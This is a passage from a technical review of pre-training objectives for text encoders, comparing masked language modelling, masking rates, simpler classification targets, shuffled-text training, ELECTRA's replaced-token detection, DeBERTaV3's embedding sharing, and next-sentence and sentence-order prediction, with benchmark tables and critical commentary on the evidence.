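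A better test is to keep the masks out of the encoder and see whether the encoder improves. Meng and colleagues do this in MAE-LM, whose encoder receives only the visible tokens. A small four-layer decoder then takes the encoder's vectors together with the masks and makes the predictions. The team discards this decoder after training. Trained on BERT's 16GB of text, MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on GLUE, against 85.2 for a RoBERTa that the team trained in the same setting. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 84.1 F1 against 81.5. The gain varied by task. MAE-LM scored 79.1 against 75.5 on a small entailment dataset, but did slightly worse on grammaticality judgements, with 63.1 against 64.3.

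Variants of the design help locate the cause. Adding the decoder but leaving the masks in the encoder gave 85.1, so the extra layers alone didn't help. In another variant, the encoder still received the masks, but the decoder was given the plain [MASK] vector at those positions instead of the encoder's output. This scored 85.9, most of the full gain. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from training the encoder to turn mask vectors into predictions, as the capacity argument would suggest. Replacing the masks with random words gave only 85.1, which Meng and colleagues attribute to random words damaging the context. The decoder's size also matters, since MAE-LM with six decoder layers scored 84.8, below ordinary MLM.

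### How much to mask

Devlin and colleagues' masking rate of 15 per cent became a convention that few developers questioned. Wettig and colleagues tested it with a fast training recipe of 23,000 updates on short sequences, about 12 billion tokens in total. The best rate rose with model size, from 15 per cent for 51 million parameters to 20 per cent for 124 million and 40 per cent for 354 million. For the largest model, increasing the rate from 15 to 40 per cent raised MNLI accuracy from 84.2 to 84.5 and F1 on the first version of SQuAD from 88.0 to 89.8.

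An encoder's skill at predicting masked tokens appears to be a poor guide to the quality of its vectors. An encoder trained with 80 per cent of tokens masked had a perplexity of 1,141, meaning that it typically gave the right word a probability of about one in 1,141. Almost anyone would fail at the same task with only a fifth of the words visible. Yet after fine-tuning, this encoder scored 80.8 on MNLI, compared with 61.5 for a network that started from random parameters. On a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, its accuracy was about 90 per cent of that of the model trained with 15 per cent masking. Its accuracy dropped most clearly on constructions that link distant parts of a sentence, such as a question word and the gap it belongs to.

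The masking rate determines both how much text the encoder loses and how many predictions it makes. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects. When they hid 40 per cent of tokens but scored only half of those, MNLI fell from 84.5 to 83.7, so fewer predictions hurt performance. To make more predictions while hiding less text at once, they copied each sequence and hid a different set of tokens in each copy. Predicting 40 per cent of tokens while hiding 20 per cent at a time gave 85.7, and hiding 5 per cent at a time gave 86.9. The last setting needs eight copies of every sequence, and so about eight times the computation, which makes it useful for understanding MLM but impractical for pre-training. The experiment shows that higher masking rates help by giving the encoder more predictions to learn from, even though they make each prediction harder.

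A higher masking rate also removes more of the nearby clues. At 15 per cent, a masked "Hong" is usually easy to predict because the "Kong" beside it is still visible. At 40 per cent, a whole phrase like this is eight times as likely to be masked, and the encoder then has to use more distant context. Some developers get the same effect by masking whole spans or strongly associated words. Wettig and colleagues found that random masking did about as well as these methods when each used its best rate.

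The case for masking 40 per cent of tokens weakens with longer training. After 125,000 updates, the model trained at 15 per cent scored 87.5 on MNLI, against 86.6 for the model trained at 40 per cent, and the two were close on most other tasks. Wettig and colleagues could do only one pre-training run per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

### Simpler targets

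If an encoder can learn from a task at which it mostly fails, perhaps it doesn't need to predict words at all. Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*, replaced MLM with five easier classification tasks:

- Shuffle: decide whether each token has moved from its original place in the text.
- Random: decide whether each token is a random substitute.
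- Shuffle + random: decide whether each token is original, moved or a random substitute.
- Token type: decide whether a masked token is a common function word, a digit, a punctuation mark or a content word.
- First character: predict the first character of a masked token, from 29 classes.

They gave each model the layout of BERT-base, the same books and Wikipedia text, and five days on two graphics processors.

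| Objective | GLUE average | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| MLM | 77.6 | 84.8 |
| Shuffle + random | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| First character | 76.7 | 82.0 |
| Random | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| Token type | 72.5 | 78.6 |
| Shuffle | 71.2 | 74.8 |

Shuffle + random, which makes a three-way choice about each token, thus beat MLM, which predicts whole words, on average on GLUE, but not on SQuAD. Shuffle + random scored higher on all four of the smallest GLUE datasets, while MLM scored higher on three of the four largest, including MNLI (80.1 against 78.6). Results on small datasets may depend more on what the encoder learned in pre-training, but they are also noisier.

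Equal training time is a questionable basis for this comparison. Computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary is slow, so a model with a simpler objective can process more text in five days. Yamaguchi and colleagues answer that shuffle + random also did better after a similar number of passes over the data. But when Alajrami and Aletras later trained models on the two objectives for the same number of updates, both averaged 79.8.

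The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is another problem. For the BERT-base models, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for MLM than for shuffle. They raised the shuffle rate fivefold for a smaller model with eight layers, which had a GLUE average of 77.8, compared with 71.2 for the BERT-base shuffle model, which has more than twice as many parameters. The poor result for shuffle in the table may be due more to the training settings than to the task.

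### Character codes and random labels

Alajrami and Aletras studied what such encoders represent. They kept MLM, shuffle + random and first character, and added two targets that look even less like language. The first is the remainder when the sum of the masked token's numerical character codes is divided by five. The codes for "cat" are 99, 97 and 116, which sum to 312 and leave a remainder of 2; "dog" gives 4. The second is one of five labels, assigned to each masked token at random.

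They trained all five versions at three sizes on the same 2.7 billion tokens. The base model has 12 layers, the medium model eight and the small model four. Every model processed 16 million sequences. Fine-tuning gave these GLUE averages:

| Objective | Base | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Shuffle + random | 79.8 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| First character | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
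| Character-code sum | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Random labels | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

They then ran nine probes on the [CLS] vector at every layer, covering sentence length, the depth of the syntactic tree, the sentence's main phrases (its top constituents), swapped neighbouring words, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject and the object are singular or plural, whether a noun or verb has been replaced by another, and swapped clauses. The table shows some of the base models' scores at their best layers, as percentages. The last column gives Jawahar and colleagues' results for an untrained BERT.

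| Probe | MLM | Shuffle + random | First character | Character-code sum | Random labels | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Top constituents | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Swapped words | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Tense | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Replaced noun or verb | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
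| Swapped clauses | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 |

Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the objective may have little effect on what the encoder learns about language, and that data and model size could matter more. In one example, they mistakenly report that MLM scored 83.6 per cent on the top constituents probe, just ahead of 81.4 for character-code sums. In their table, 83.6 is the score for shuffle + random, and MLM has 76.9. Character-code sums, a supposedly meaningless target, therefore beat MLM by 4.5 points on this probe, which supports their conclusion more strongly than the figures they cite.

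For the four targets that an encoder can learn, the conclusion fits most of the probes. There is a simple reason why it might. First characters and code sums look arbitrary, but they are fixed properties of the missing word, so an encoder can predict them only by working out which words would fit. If f(w) is the class of word w, the best estimate for class c is

p(c | x̂) = Σ_{w: f(w)=c} p(w | x̂)

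which adds up the probabilities of all the words in that class. Yamaguchi and colleagues make the same point informally about first characters. Calling these targets non-linguistic is therefore misleading. They ask for much the same knowledge as MLM and give less detailed feedback: a choice among five classes carries at most 2.3 bits, and a choice among 30,000 tokens up to 14.9.

This loss of detail shows up in the probe for replaced nouns and verbs, because detecting a replacement requires knowing which particular words suit a context. MLM scored highest on this probe, followed by shuffle + random, first character, code sums and random labels, and the order was the same at all three model sizes. The scores are low and some gaps are small, but the consistent order suggests that the differences are real. The objective matters in a different way for detecting swapped words, where shuffle +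 random came first at every size, as one would expect of an encoder trained to spot misplaced words.

The claim about data and size has less support. All the models were trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of data. Going from the small to the base model raised MLM's GLUE average by 5.1 points. Among the base models with learnable targets, the choice of objective made a difference of up to 4.6 points, nearly as much.

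The clearest apparent counterexample to the conclusion is the base model trained on random labels, which scores far below MLM on swapped words (68.9 against 86.5) and tense (72.1 against 88.5), but this model probably just trained badly. Alajrami and Aletras used a learning rate of 0.000005 for it, a twentieth of the rate for MLM, and it did worse on GLUE than a model with a third as many layers. At medium size, where both objectives had the same learning rate, random labels scored 86.1 on tense against 85.9 for MLM, and 74.2 on swapped words against 80.8. The base model's low score on tense is therefore weak evidence about the objective, but the deficit on swapped words is better evidence because it persists at medium and small size.

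Random labels carry no information about the text, yet training on them surprisingly produces useful vectors. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the encoder learns which words tend to occur together. Alternatively, almost any training may change how [CLS] gathers information from the other tokens in ways that help a probe. Probing untrained medium and small networks would show how much of the score is due to training, but the paper's only untrained baseline is BERT-base.

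The training was also short. The base models processed one sixteenth as many sequences as BERT did, and the one trained with MLM averaged 79.8 on GLUE, against 82.1 for the released BERT. Rankings can change as training continues: in Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, shuffle + random was behind MLM after one day and ahead after five. A richer target might gain an advantage later, once an encoder has learned all it can from predicting five classes. Every probe, including the one for swapped clauses, also tests only single sentences, so the results leave open whether encoders trained with these objectives differ in what they learn about the relations between sentences.

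### Scrambled word order

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base with ordinary MLM but changed the input. They used 16GB of text and shuffled the words of every sentence so that none stayed in its original place. If MLM works by teaching grammar, this should ruin the training, because English grammar depends heavily on word order. The shuffled text still preserves information about which words share a sentence.

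In milder versions, runs of two, three or four words stayed together. Sinha and colleagues also trained two baselines, one on words drawn at random according to their frequency and one on normal text but without position vectors. They trained each type of model three times, then fine-tuned on normal sentences. PAWS, in the table below, tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, so performance should depend on word order. For the last column, they hid a verb and checked, without fine-tuning, whether the model gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing gives 50 per cent on this test.

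| Training text | MNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words kept | 83.8 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Normal, without position vectors | 63.4 | 57.2 | not reported |
| Random words by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, full shuffling lowered the average by only 3.3 points, while the random-word baseline lowered it by 18. Sinha and colleagues conclude that MLM succeeds largely because of statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning can supply much of the word-order information a task needs. To check the second claim, they shuffled the fine-tuning data too. Accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks, including PAWS, but only slightly on two. The models had therefore been learning word order during fine-tuning, and some of the benchmarks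 hardly required word-order information.

Their own verb-agreement test is the best objection to a broad reading of this result. Accuracy fell from 91.2 per cent with normal MLM to 59.0 per cent with shuffled sentences, a little below the model trained on random words, whose scores varied widely between runs. The shuffled model thus lacks a basic piece of English grammar that normal MLM teaches, and its fine-tuned score of 82.6 on MNLI does not show this. The test does put the shuffled model at a disadvantage, since it had never been trained on sentences in normal order.

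Results from trained probes were hard to interpret. On the last layer, the word-by-word shuffled model beat the normal one at identifying whether the object was singular or plural, by 83.4 to 75.9 per cent, and at identifying particular words in the sentence, by 64.0 to 31.8. It did much worse at detecting swapped neighbouring words, scoring 58.4 to the normal model's 81.8. Using the last layer may have put the normal model at a disadvantage, since probe scores in MLM encoders often drop at the top. On syntactic parsing of newspaper text, a non-linear probe scored 79.4 on the shuffled model and 80.1 on the random-word baseline, which could not have learned how words combine. Much of that accuracy presumably came from training the probe.

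The model without position vectors was trained on normal text, yet it did far worse than the shuffled model, which had position vectors but saw words in the wrong order. Positions in shuffled text still show roughly which words belong together, because each word stays within its sentence. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the entire input sequence instead, the resulting model performed better than the one without position vectors but worse than the one trained on shuffled sentences. Knowing which words are near each other seems to provide a good part of what MLM needs from position.

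The words stayed within their sentences, so the sentences stayed in order. The encoder could still learn which words tend to appear in neighbouring sentences, and might have learned something about how a text develops from one sentence to the next. GLUE and PAWS contain only single sentences and short pairs, so they provide little evidence of whether it did.

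## Detecting replaced tokens

In the masked sentence about the storm and the night train, the encoder had to predict only three of the 20 tokens. Replaced-token detection (RTD), the objective of ELECTRA, trains the encoder to label all 20 as original or replaced and keeps [MASK] out of its input. Although the encoder chooses between only two labels instead of predicting whole words, ELECTRA-Base scores almost three points higher on GLUE than a BERT of the same size trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. Probes also recover more linguistic information from ELECTRA's vectors than from BERT's, but averages of ELECTRA's vectors make poor sentence representations.

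### One training step

RTD trains two encoders together, a generator and a discriminator. The generator is a small masked language model. Developers keep and fine-tune the discriminator, so "ELECTRA" normally refers to it alone.

At each step, the training program puts [MASK] at 15 per cent of the positions. The generator outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of them, and the program draws one token at random from each distribution. It puts these tokens where the masks were and passes the result to the discriminator, which estimates for every position t the probability that the token is original:

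D(t) = sigmoid(w · h_t)

Here h_t is the discriminator's output vector, w is a learned vector, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The generator's loss, L_G, is the MLM loss at the masked positions. The discriminator's loss is

L_D = −Σ_{t original} log D(t) − Σ_{t replaced} log(1 − D(t))

Clark and colleagues minimise L_G + λL_D with λ = 50, a value they picked from five candidates. The weight is large because a two-way choice usually has a much lower loss than a choice among 30,000 tokens.

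Suppose the program masks "airport", "train" and "slept", and the generator samples "harbour", "train" and "ate" to fill those positions. The discriminator then receives "The storm closed the harbour on Friday, so we took the night train to Vienna and ate badly." The losses below use made-up probabilities.

| Original token | Generator's probability for it | Token drawn | Label | D(t) | Discriminator's loss |
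|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport | 0.3 | harbour | replaced | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| train | 0.6 | train | original | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| slept | 0.2 | ate | replaced | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| the other 17 | none | unchanged | original | 0.98 each | 0.34 in total |

The generator's loss is 3.32, the discriminator's is 1.67, and the weighted total is about 87. "Harbour" is hard to detect as a replacement because storms can close harbours. The best clue is that people who end up on a night train to Vienna are more likely to have planned to fly than to sail.

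The generator happened to restore "train", so that token counts as original. Clark and colleagues found that labelling restored tokens this way moderately improved results on downstream tasks. It is also the only sensible label, because the token matches the source text and the input contains no sign that it was masked. However, correct guesses make replacements scarce. If the generator restored half of the 77 masked tokens in a 512-token sequence, only about 38 replacements would remain. For ELECTRA-Large, Clark and colleagues raised the masking rate to 25 per cent because the generator was restoring too many tokens.

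### Why the training is not adversarial

ELECTRA pairs a generator with a discriminator, as a generative adversarial network does, but its generator is trained only to predict the masked tokens, rather than to produce fakes that the discriminator cannot detect. Gradients from the discriminator's loss, L_D, do not reach the generator's layers because they cannot pass back through the random sampling of replacement tokens.

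Clark and colleagues also tried an adversarial version, using reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through the random sampling of tokens. Its generator predicted 58 per cent of masked tokens correctly, compared with 65 per cent for an ordinary generator of the same size. It also put most of its probability on a single token, so the replacements had little variety. The resulting discriminator still beat BERT but did worse than the standard ELECTRA.

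RTD works best when the replacements are moderately plausible. Yamaguchi and colleagues' "random" task, which is essentially RTD with randomly drawn substitutes, scored below MLM on GLUE. Larger generators produce more plausible replacements, but Clark and colleagues got the best results from generators a quarter to a half the size of the discriminator. They speculate that a stronger generator makes the discriminator use its parameters to model the generator instead of the language.

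### Where the gain comes from

Unlike BERT, ELECTRA makes a prediction at every position, reads text without [MASK], and makes a binary choice instead of predicting a word. To separate the effects of these differences, Clark and colleagues trained encoders on intermediate objectives.

| Objective | Input at the chosen positions | Positions scored | Prediction | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | mostly [MASK] | 15% | word | 82.2 |
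| Replace MLM | generator's tokens | 15% | word | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA 15% | generator's tokens | 15% | original or replaced | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | generator's tokens | all | word | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | generator's tokens | all | original or replaced | 85.0 |

None of these encoders, including the BERT baseline that Clark and colleagues trained, used next-sentence prediction. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between the released BERT and ELECTRA, which also differ in whether they were trained on next-sentence prediction.

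Most of the 2.8-point gain comes from scoring every position, which adds 1.9 points when the encoder predicts words and 2.6 when it detects replacements. This fits Wettig and colleagues' finding that MLM encoders improve when they make more predictions per text.

Replacing [MASK] in the input with a generator's guesses adds only 0.2 points. This may understate the harm from masks, because a wrong guess can mislead the encoder about the context, whereas a mask does not. Meng and colleagues gained 0.9 points in their own setting by keeping both masks and substitutes out of the encoder.

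Replacing word prediction with the yes-or-no question makes no difference when the encoder answers it at 15 per cent of positions, and adds 0.7 points when the encoder answers it at every position. This gain is hard to interpret because All-Tokens MLM already contains something close to RTD. Most tokens in its input are correct, so Clark and colleagues added a mechanism that estimates the probability that each token should just be copied, which is nearly the same as judging whether the token is original. The gain may therefore come more from no longer having to predict words than from detecting replacements.

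Each score is the median of ten fine-tuning runs, but all ten start from the same pre-trained encoder. Pre-training again with another random seed could easily change a score by 0.2 points, perhaps more.

ELECTRA learns faster than BERT, and it also scored higher when Clark and colleagues trained small versions of both models until their scores stopped rising. With equal computation, the small ELECTRA scored 79.9 and the small BERT 75.1.

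Other teams have reproduced the advantage, though its size varies. In *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained their own base-size models on BERT's text. ELECTRA scored 84.6 on GLUE and BERT 83.5, a gap of 1.2 points before rounding. On SQuAD 2.0 the gap was over five points of F1. In *XLM-E*, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained encoders with each objective on text in 100 languages, using the same learning rate and number of updates. On a multilingual question-answering test, RTD scored 67.4 F1 and MLM 64.0. Equal updates favour RTD somewhat, since each RTD update also trains the generator and so uses more compute.

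Clark and colleagues also trained the discriminator to predict whether an input had been corrupted at all, leaving 20 per cent of input sentences uncorrupted for this purpose. To their surprise, scores fell slightly. This task concerns a single input rather than the relation between two segments, so the result is only weak evidence about tasks such as NSP.

### What a yes-or-no label can teach

A label with two values carries at most one bit, but answering well can take much more knowledge than that. Clark and colleagues derived the best possible answer for a token in a given context:

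D* = p(a + g) / (ap + g)

Here p is the probability that real text has this token in this context, g is the generator's probability for it, and a is the number of unmasked tokens per masked one, about 5.7 when 15 per cent of tokens are masked. Suppose g is 0.2 for the token "harbour". The best answer is then 0.77 if p is 0.1, and 0.03 if p is 0.001. An ideal discriminator therefore has to estimate how well the visible word fits, but unlike a masked language model, it doesn't have to predict which other words would fit.

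Solving the equation for p lets ELECTRA work as a masked language model. Clark and colleagues tested this with ELECTRA-Base, considering only the generator's 100 most probable tokens for each masked position. It chose the right token 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for BERT-Base. Some of this accuracy comes from the generator, because its probabilities enter the calculation and a generator of that size gets about 65 per cent right alone. The other ten points or so must come from the discriminator, which was never trained to predict masked tokens.

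Shen and colleagues argue that the binary task of detecting replaced tokens is too easy to teach a model enough about meaning. Their model, TEAMS, also learns to pick the original token at each masked position from six candidates. The base-size version scored 85.6 on GLUE, about a point above their ELECTRA baseline, and 84.5 on SQuAD 2.0, where ELECTRA scored 81.5. At large size, the GLUE gain shrank to 0.2 points. TEAMS also gives each task its own final layer and shares the lower layers between generator and discriminator, so these scores don't show how much of the gain comes from the second task.

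### Linguistic information by layer

Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA by compression, which is higher when a property is easier to extract from the vectors. They used five tasks: grammatical relations between words, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference, and relations between two nouns, such as an entity and its destination. The table gives each model's best layer.

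| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 15.25 | 14.13 | 16.15 |
| Named entities | 16.87 | 15.46 | 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 | 13.32 | 14.44 |
| Coreference | 4.58 | 3.97 | 5.88 |
| Relations between nouns | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.37 |

ELECTRA comes first on every task, but its lead over BERT ranges from almost nothing on named entities to 28 per cent on coreference. Coreference often links expressions in different parts of a text, so an objective that rewards checking each word against its context would plausibly help there.

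Fayyaz and colleagues used a "centre of gravity", the average layer number weighted by compression, to conclude that ELECTRA holds this information in deeper layers than BERT. Their layer-by-layer scores support a weaker version of the claim. For coreference, ELECTRA's centre of gravity is about 0.3 layers deeper than BERT's, and its peak is at layer 10 instead of layer 9. For semantic roles and noun relations, the centres almost coincide. For named entities, ELECTRA's centre is about 0.2 layers shallower, and its peak is at layer 6 instead of layer 9. The models differ more clearly near the top, where ELECTRA loses less grammatical information. At the eleventh layer, compression for grammatical relations is 15.4 in ELECTRA and 12.1 in BERT.

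Fayyaz and colleagues suggest the objectives explain this. BERT and XLNet must recover particular tokens at the output, so their last layers turn contextual vectors back into something closer to word identity, as Voita and colleagues observed in MLM. ELECTRA must detect replacements instead, which depends on context right up to the last layer. The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the team probed released models, which differ in more than their objectives. The ELECTRA they probed may also have had much more training. They used the public base-size checkpoint, which Shen and colleagues identify as ELECTRA-Base++, the version trained on the larger text collection for four million updates. Probing the encoders from Clark and colleagues' ablation in the same way would test the explanation much better.

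### DeBERTaV3 and the shared vocabulary

ELECTRA's generator and discriminator share their context-independent token vectors. Clark and colleagues found that sharing raised the GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3 when the generator was as large as the discriminator. They suggest that MLM is especially good at training these vectors because each prediction updates the vector of every token in the vocabulary, whereas training the discriminator updates only the vectors of tokens in its input.

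He and colleagues argue that sharing also does harm. When they replaced MLM with RTD in DeBERTa, the shared vectors E received corrections from both losses:

∂L_G/∂E + λ · ∂L_D/∂E

MLM pulls the vectors of similar words together because those words fit the same gaps, while RTD pushes them apart because the discriminator has to tell a word from a close substitute. He et al. call the result a "tug-of-war". Giving each network its own vectors ended the conflict and made training converge faster, but the discriminator no longer benefited from what the generator had learned.

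Their remedy, gradient-disentangled embedding sharing, builds the discriminator's token vectors from two parts:

E_D = sg(E_G) + E_Δ

E_G contains the generator's vectors, and E_Δ is a correction that starts at zero. The stop-gradient operator sg leaves the values of E_G unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back to it. The RTD loss can therefore change only E_Δ, while the MLM loss trains E_G. If MLM has placed "harbour" close to "port", the discriminator can separate them through E_Δ without changing the generator's vectors. After training, He and colleagues add E_G and E_Δ and keep the sum.

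They tested each change on base-size models trained on Wikipedia and books.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with MLM | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| RTD, shared vectors | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| RTD, separate vectors | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| RTD, gradient-disentangled sharing | 89.3 | 87.2 |

Replacing MLM with RTD accounts for 2.5 of the 3.0 points gained on MNLI and 3.8 of the 4.7 on SQuAD, and the new way of sharing embeddings adds the rest. The generator has half as many layers as the discriminator, so it adds roughly half the discriminator's computation to each update. He and colleagues do not report correcting for this, so some of the gain attributed to RTD may come from the extra computation.

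The released base models differ by less on MNLI, where DeBERTaV3 scores 90.6 and DeBERTa scores 88.8, even though DeBERTaV3 was trained on twice as much text. One possible reason is that the gap between MLM and replaced token detection narrows with longer training.

He and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors. With separate vectors, it was 0.45 for the generator and 0.02 for the discriminator, and their method raised the discriminator's average to 0.29. They take higher similarity as a sign that the vectors preserve more meaning, but they averaged over all pairs in a sample of the vocabulary. Most of those pairs are unrelated words, and a component common to all the vectors would also raise the average. The fine-tuning scores are better evidence that the method works. They also show that a good RTD encoder still benefits from MLM, which helps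 train its token vectors.

### Poor sentence vectors

Many search and matching systems compute one vector per sentence in advance and compare sentences by the cosine between their vectors. Rep, Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, fine-tuned encoders for this use on the STS Benchmark, a GLUE dataset of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They averaged each sentence's token vectors and measured how closely the cosines ranked the pairs as people had, with 100 being a perfect match. BERT-base scored 82.7 and ELECTRA-Base 66.8.

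Clark and colleagues report that ELECTRA-Base outscores BERT-Base on the same benchmark, 87.7 to 85.8, when the encoder reads both sentences together, with attention between them. ELECTRA therefore does not simply lack the information, and the problem arises when each sentence is averaged into a single vector before the comparison.

Rep and colleagues traced the problem to the top layers. They removed all the layers above a chosen one and fine-tuned the rest of the encoder. ELECTRA's score rose to 78.1 at layer 9 and then fell sharply, while BERT's kept rising through the last layer. The same drop appeared in the small and large ELECTRA models, in ELECTRA-type models for Korean, German and Spanish, and in DeBERTaV3.

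The generator is the best control because it has the same kind of layers as the discriminator, learned from the same text and shares its token vectors, but was trained with MLM. It scored 82.6, level with BERT, although it has only 33 million parameters. The discriminator has 109 million, which should have helped it, and neither the training text nor the vocabulary can explain its poor result. Randomly initialised versions of the networks all behaved alike at every layer above the input, which also suggests that pre-training is the cause.

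Retrieval shows a similar gap. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 2025 in which researchers fine-tuned different encoders with the same recipe. In Warner and colleagues' comparison, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, while BERT-base scored 38.9 and ModernBERT-base 41.6. On MTEB, a broader benchmark for text embeddings, Le Breton and colleagues obtained 26.9 for DeBERTaV3-base and between 45 and 49 for BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

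Researchers disagree about why RTD encoders produce weak embeddings. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) compared French encoders trained on the same text. Shtopko and colleagues report that this team attributes the RTD encoder's weakness to DeBERTa's architecture, but argue that the objective is the cause. RTD doesn't require a token's final vector to record which token it is or which tokens are next to it, so an average of these vectors may contain little information about the sentence's content. Shtopko and colleagues add that DeBERTa encoders trained with MLM don't have this problem. ELECTRA also supports their view, because it uses BERT's architecture and has the same weakness.

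Fayyaz and colleagues could extract coreference more easily from ELECTRA's last layer than from any layer of BERT, so this account needs some care. A probe can learn to use only the helpful directions in a vector, whereas cosine similarity uses all of them, so the directions that vary most dominate the comparison. In an RTD encoder's last layer, those may be the directions that encode whether a token was replaced. Fine-tuning could in principle rearrange the vectors, but the STS Benchmark's roughly 5,800 training pairs may be too few for that.

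### Repairs and recent encoders

The simplest fix is to remove the top layers. When Rep and colleagues chose the layer on validation data, they kept only three of ELECTRA's 12 layers and scored 75.3 on the test data. That score is fairer to compare with 66.8 than the 78.1 at layer 9, which was picked because it was the highest test score. DeBERTaV3 reached 82.0 with seven layers, almost matching BERT.

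Another fix supports the view that the objective is responsible. Before fine-tuning, Rep and colleagues trained the encoders further with MLM on sentences from two entailment datasets. ELECTRA's score rose to 79.9 and DeBERTaV3's to 83.6, while BERT's barely changed. The drop in ELECTRA's top layers also shrank.

Shtopko and colleagues, who work at the software company Knowledgator, instead changed pre-training itself. Their encoders of November 2026 learn mainly by RTD but have a second task that makes each final vector record its neighbours. For every token, the training program picks a window of 3 to 12 tokens around it and tries to reconstruct the token from the vectors at the two ends of the window. It mixes these in proportion to distance:

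b = (1 − α)h_l + αh_r

where h_l and h_r are the left and right end vectors and α runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. In the window "the night train to Vienna", the target "train" is in the middle, so α is 0.5 and the program must recover "train" from an equal mix of the vectors for "the" and "Vienna". A small network, which the team discards after training, turns the rescaled mixture into a prediction. The target is always the original token, even where the generator has replaced it.

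The English model, with 31 million parameters, averaged 86.0 on GLUE and 51.1 on MTEB. Ettin, an MLM encoder of about the same size, scored 83.5 and 50.9. The English model combines the usual strength of RTD in classification with embeddings as good as those of a comparable MLM encoder. But Shtopko and colleagues did not train a version without the window task, and the two encoders also differ in architecture and training text, so the comparison cannot establish that the window task caused the higher scores.

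Their tuning of the window loss weight provides more direct evidence. A larger weight improved MTEB scores and lowered GLUE scores, and a smaller one did the opposite. They chose 0.003 but published no scores for the other weights. If the trade-off is real, the two objectives conflict in how they shape the final vectors, and no single encoder will be best for both uses.

RTD is also still used for purposes other than producing embeddings. *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026), a study of ways to split text into tokens, tests each tokenizer by training a small DeBERTaV3-style encoder with RTD on text in 104 languages. Each run covers only about 2 billion tokens, and RTD suits such short runs because it provides a label for every token.

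## Next-sentence and sentence-order prediction

Unlike RTD, next-sentence prediction (NSP) and sentence-order prediction (SOP) constrain the input as well as the loss, because each sequence must contain two segments. The BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT papers each report experiments supporting a different choice of sentence-level loss, but most of these experiments changed the loss and the input together, so it is hard to tell which one affected the scores.

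### The loss and the examples

Both tasks train a small classifier on the [CLS] vector. *NSP-BERT* (2021), which reuses BERT's NSP classifier to label texts from a few examples, gives the calculation as

s = W_nsp · tanh(W·h + b)

where h is the encoder's output vector for [CLS], W and b are a learned matrix and vector, and W_nsp is a learned matrix with two rows, one per label. Softmax turns the two numbers in s into probabilities, and the loss is −log q(n | x), where q(n | x) is the probability of the correct label n for the input x. Devlin and colleagues add the average NSP loss to the average MLM loss and train on the sum. SOP needs no change to the formula, only different examples.

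NSP examples pair a segment from the corpus with either the next segment in the same document or a segment from another document, each half the time. SOP examples always use two consecutive segments from one document, with their order swapped half the time. The table shows all four kinds of example, built from one short passage about a journey. Real segments are usually much longer.

| Example | First segment | Second segment | Label |
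|---|---|---|---|
| NSP positive | The storm closed the airport on Friday. We took the night train to Vienna instead. | Our carriage had no heating. By morning nobody had slept. | next |
| NSP negative | The storm closed the airport on Friday. We took the night train to Vienna instead. | Tomatoes need six hours of sun a day. Water them at the roots. | other document |
| SOP positive | The storm closed the airport on Friday. We took the night train to Vienna instead. | Our carriage had no heating. By morning nobody had slept. | original order |
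| SOP negative | Our carriage had no heating. By morning nobody had slept. | The storm closed the airport on Friday. We took the night train to Vienna instead. | swapped |

The two objectives use identical positives. The NSP negative switches from travel to gardening, so it differs from the positive in topic as well as continuity. A classifier can detect the switch from vocabulary alone, because "train" and "carriage" tend to occur together and rarely appear with "tomato". It doesn't need to infer that the travellers boarded the train before they spent a cold night on it.

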